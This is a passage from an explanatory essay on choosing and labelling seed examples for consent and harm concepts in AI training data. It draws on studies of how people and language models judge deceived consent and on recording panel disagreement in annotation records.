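A teacher can't avoid choosing between the two standards by leaving out cases of deception. The informed patient, the medicated patient and the threatened clerk have the same label under both standards, so they don't show which concept the guideline refers to. Of the first four examples, only the lie about insurance does. It therefore belongs near the front, but the team needs to decide on its label before using it.

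The later cases keep the learner from taking the chosen standard too far. A learner given ordinary labels might conclude that lies never matter, and the hip operation case corrects this. With theoretical labels, the truthful surgeon case shows that it is the lie that defeats consent, since the patient pays either way. Once the team has settled the label for the impulsive patient, that case shows whether the policy also requires a good decision.

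Suppose instead that three of the first four cases were a robbery, blackmail and a threat of dismissal, and the fourth was a free and informed yes. The learner might conclude that a yes counts unless somebody made a threat. Under ordinary labels, this rule would get two of the ten cases wrong, the medicated patient and the hip operation. Under theoretical labels, it would also be wrong to accept the yeses that depended on lies about insurance and termites, making four errors in the nine settled cases. The lopsided set causes more errors under the theoretical labels because ordinary judgement already treats threats as much more serious than most lies.

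A threat is also the easiest kind of pressure to recognise. Sommers and Bohns (2019) made a highly intrusive request to 209 people in two laboratory studies. Their paper, *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, argues that outsiders are likely to underestimate the pressure people feel to comply with such requests. A guideline may strengthen that tendency if its only example of an involuntary yes involves a threat. A useful probe case would be two police officers asking to come in without making any threat. If labellers disagree about it, the guideline needs an example of pressure without a threat.

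### How language models judge deceived consent

A language model has its own starting point. Arbel gave eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a story Sommers had used to compare kinds of lies. A customer wants reward points for a trip and doesn't care what he buys, because he plans to give it to charity. The shop clerk lies either about the points or about what the product is. Each model played many invented people, answering as each one in a separate conversation so that no answer could influence another.

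| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consent when the clerk lies about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Consent when the clerk lies about the product | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| How much the lie about the points matters to the customer | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| How much the lie about the product matters to the customer | 5.46 | 5.00 |

Like people, seven of the eight models rated consent higher when the lie was about the points, even though they judged that this lie mattered more to the customer. Arbel emphasises this agreement, but for someone choosing seed examples, the difference in how high people and models rated consent matters more. If 4 is the boundary on this 7-point scale, people on average put the lie about the points on the consent side, while the models put both lies on the other side. The models therefore drew the boundary nearer to where the theory puts it.

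An example using the same lie about insurance would therefore mostly confirm what these models already assumed if the policy followed the theory. If the policy followed ordinary judgement instead, the example would have to change that assumption, and one example might not be enough. Arbel suggests that safety training may have made the models reluctant to find consent, but the experiment couldn't test this.

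One story isn't enough to establish a model's general standard, and these models are from 2025. In another test, a customer was told there would be no fee, but the small print authorised a charge of $2.99 for each payment. The models' average rating of consent in that test was about midway between those of ordinary people and legally trained people. Neither test included seed examples. A developer should test a current model on the ten cases both without examples and with the first four.

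### Who decides when people disagree about a clear case

Many legal scholars think the lie about insurance clearly rules out consent, while 35% of Sommers' participants gave it the maximum rating of 100. This isn't a borderline case in the usual sense, and choosing only "clear" cases as seed examples doesn't help when people are confident of opposite answers.

When no one defines "consent", whoever applies the word has to decide what it means. At Bill Cosby's 2018 retrial for sexual assault, the jury asked for the legal definition of consent. As Sommers recounts, the judge told the jurors to decide what it meant to them. A company that gives its labellers the word without a definition does much the same, except that thousands of labellers may each decide differently.

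The label's purpose should determine whose judgement comes first. A hospital that checks whether patients gave valid consent needs the legal standard, whatever the public thinks. A researcher who wants to predict how people will understand a news story about consent needs the public's judgement. The choice is hard for general-purpose systems, where a user may ask, "Did I consent to that?"

Sommers warns that victims of deception may not complain because they wrongly think their consent was valid. An assistant that followed ordinary judgement could confirm their mistake. But people also need rules they can understand and recognise, and a standard far from ordinary judgement may surprise them. A speaker at the University of Oxford argued that the ordinary concept of valid consent is relevant to ethical theory itself. Even so, for general advice about consent, it is safer to follow the theory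 and explain that many people see deception differently, since false reassurance could lead someone to lose a remedy.

People who apply one concept of harm broadly tend to apply others broadly too. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, asked people whether short stories were examples of bullying, prejudice, trauma or mental disorder. In one story, a saleswoman's colleagues sometimes still play practical jokes on her after she has asked them to stop. People who counted more stories as bullying also tended to count more as trauma or prejudice, and correlations between the four concepts ranged from 0.29 to 0.47.

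On the ten bullying stories, the average agreement among 350 people was 4.58 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of 0.74. A person one standard deviation below the average would score 3.84, close to the midpoint of 3.5, and a person one standard deviation above it would score 5.32. Women, political liberals and more empathic people tended to have broader concepts of harm, but these links were weak to moderate, so a team can't infer anyone's concept of harm from these traits.

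A team of similar people could therefore agree easily on a set of seeds that many others would find too broad or too narrow. Haslam and colleagues point out that a broader concept can help people recognise suffering they used to ignore, but may also trivialise severe harm or make people oversensitive to minor harm. A sensible procedure is to ask a varied panel, including people the policy will protect and people it will restrict, to label the candidate seeds separately. One named person or committee should then settle the policy label and give a reason. The panel shows where people disagree, but it shouldn't decide by majority vote, because a majority can be wrong about a minority's interests.

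### Recording the disagreement

An average rating doesn't show whether people are unsure about a case or disagree about it. In the bunion study, ratings of whether the deceived patient had consented averaged 42 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 43. Ratings spread evenly over the whole scale would have a standard deviation of about 29, and the maximum for an average of 42 is about 49, when everyone answers either 0 or 100. Most people must therefore have answered near one end or the other, which means that they disagreed about whether she had consented rather than being unsure.

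Uncertainty and disagreement need different remedies. If everyone on the panel hesitates over a case, adding facts to the description may settle it. More facts may change nothing when half the panel is sure of one answer and half is sure of the other, and then someone has to choose a standard.

The bunion study also shows that people's answers depend heavily on the exact question. When participants were asked for a verdict as jurors, 60% said that the surgeon who lied had committed battery, defined in the study as intentionally touching someone without their authorisation. In the earlier surgery story, 66% had rated consent above the midpoint after a similar lie. The ordinary label for the lie about insurance is therefore less certain than a one-word table entry suggests, and a team should record the question's wording along with the result.

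Annotation guides don't always make room for this. The one in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which has people check an automatic scorer's judgements of conversations between AI assistants, tells them to use a notes box if a case could go either way. That is better than forcing an answer, but notes are hard to count. A separate field for each part of the judgement makes disagreements easier to find and revisit. For the patient whose surgeon lied about insurance, the record might look like this, with invented panel figures:

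| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Did she say yes? | Yes |
| Was the consent valid under the policy? | No |
| Standard | Capacity, information and voluntariness are all necessary |
| Question put to the panel | "Did she consent to the operation?" |
| Panel's answers | 12 consent, 7 not consent, 1 unsure |
| What they disagreed about | Whether a lie about cost affects consent to surgery |
| Who settled it, and why | Policy committee; patients rely on the system to recognise deception |

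The learner should normally see the policy label and the reason, not the panel's vote. If a developer trained a classifier to answer "consent" 60% of the time because 12 of 20 people did, it would learn to predict the panel's opinion. Such a classifier is useful for studying public attitudes, but in a hospital it would accept most consent obtained by deception. The vote is more useful for choosing and testing seeds. Cases with near-unanimous answers can show the parts of the concept that nearly everyone shares, while each contested case among the first four needs an explicit decision.

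The towed-car prank should stay out of the first harm set until the team makes such a decision. Its record would note that the three accounts of harm conflict over whether a few minutes of distress are enough to count as harm.
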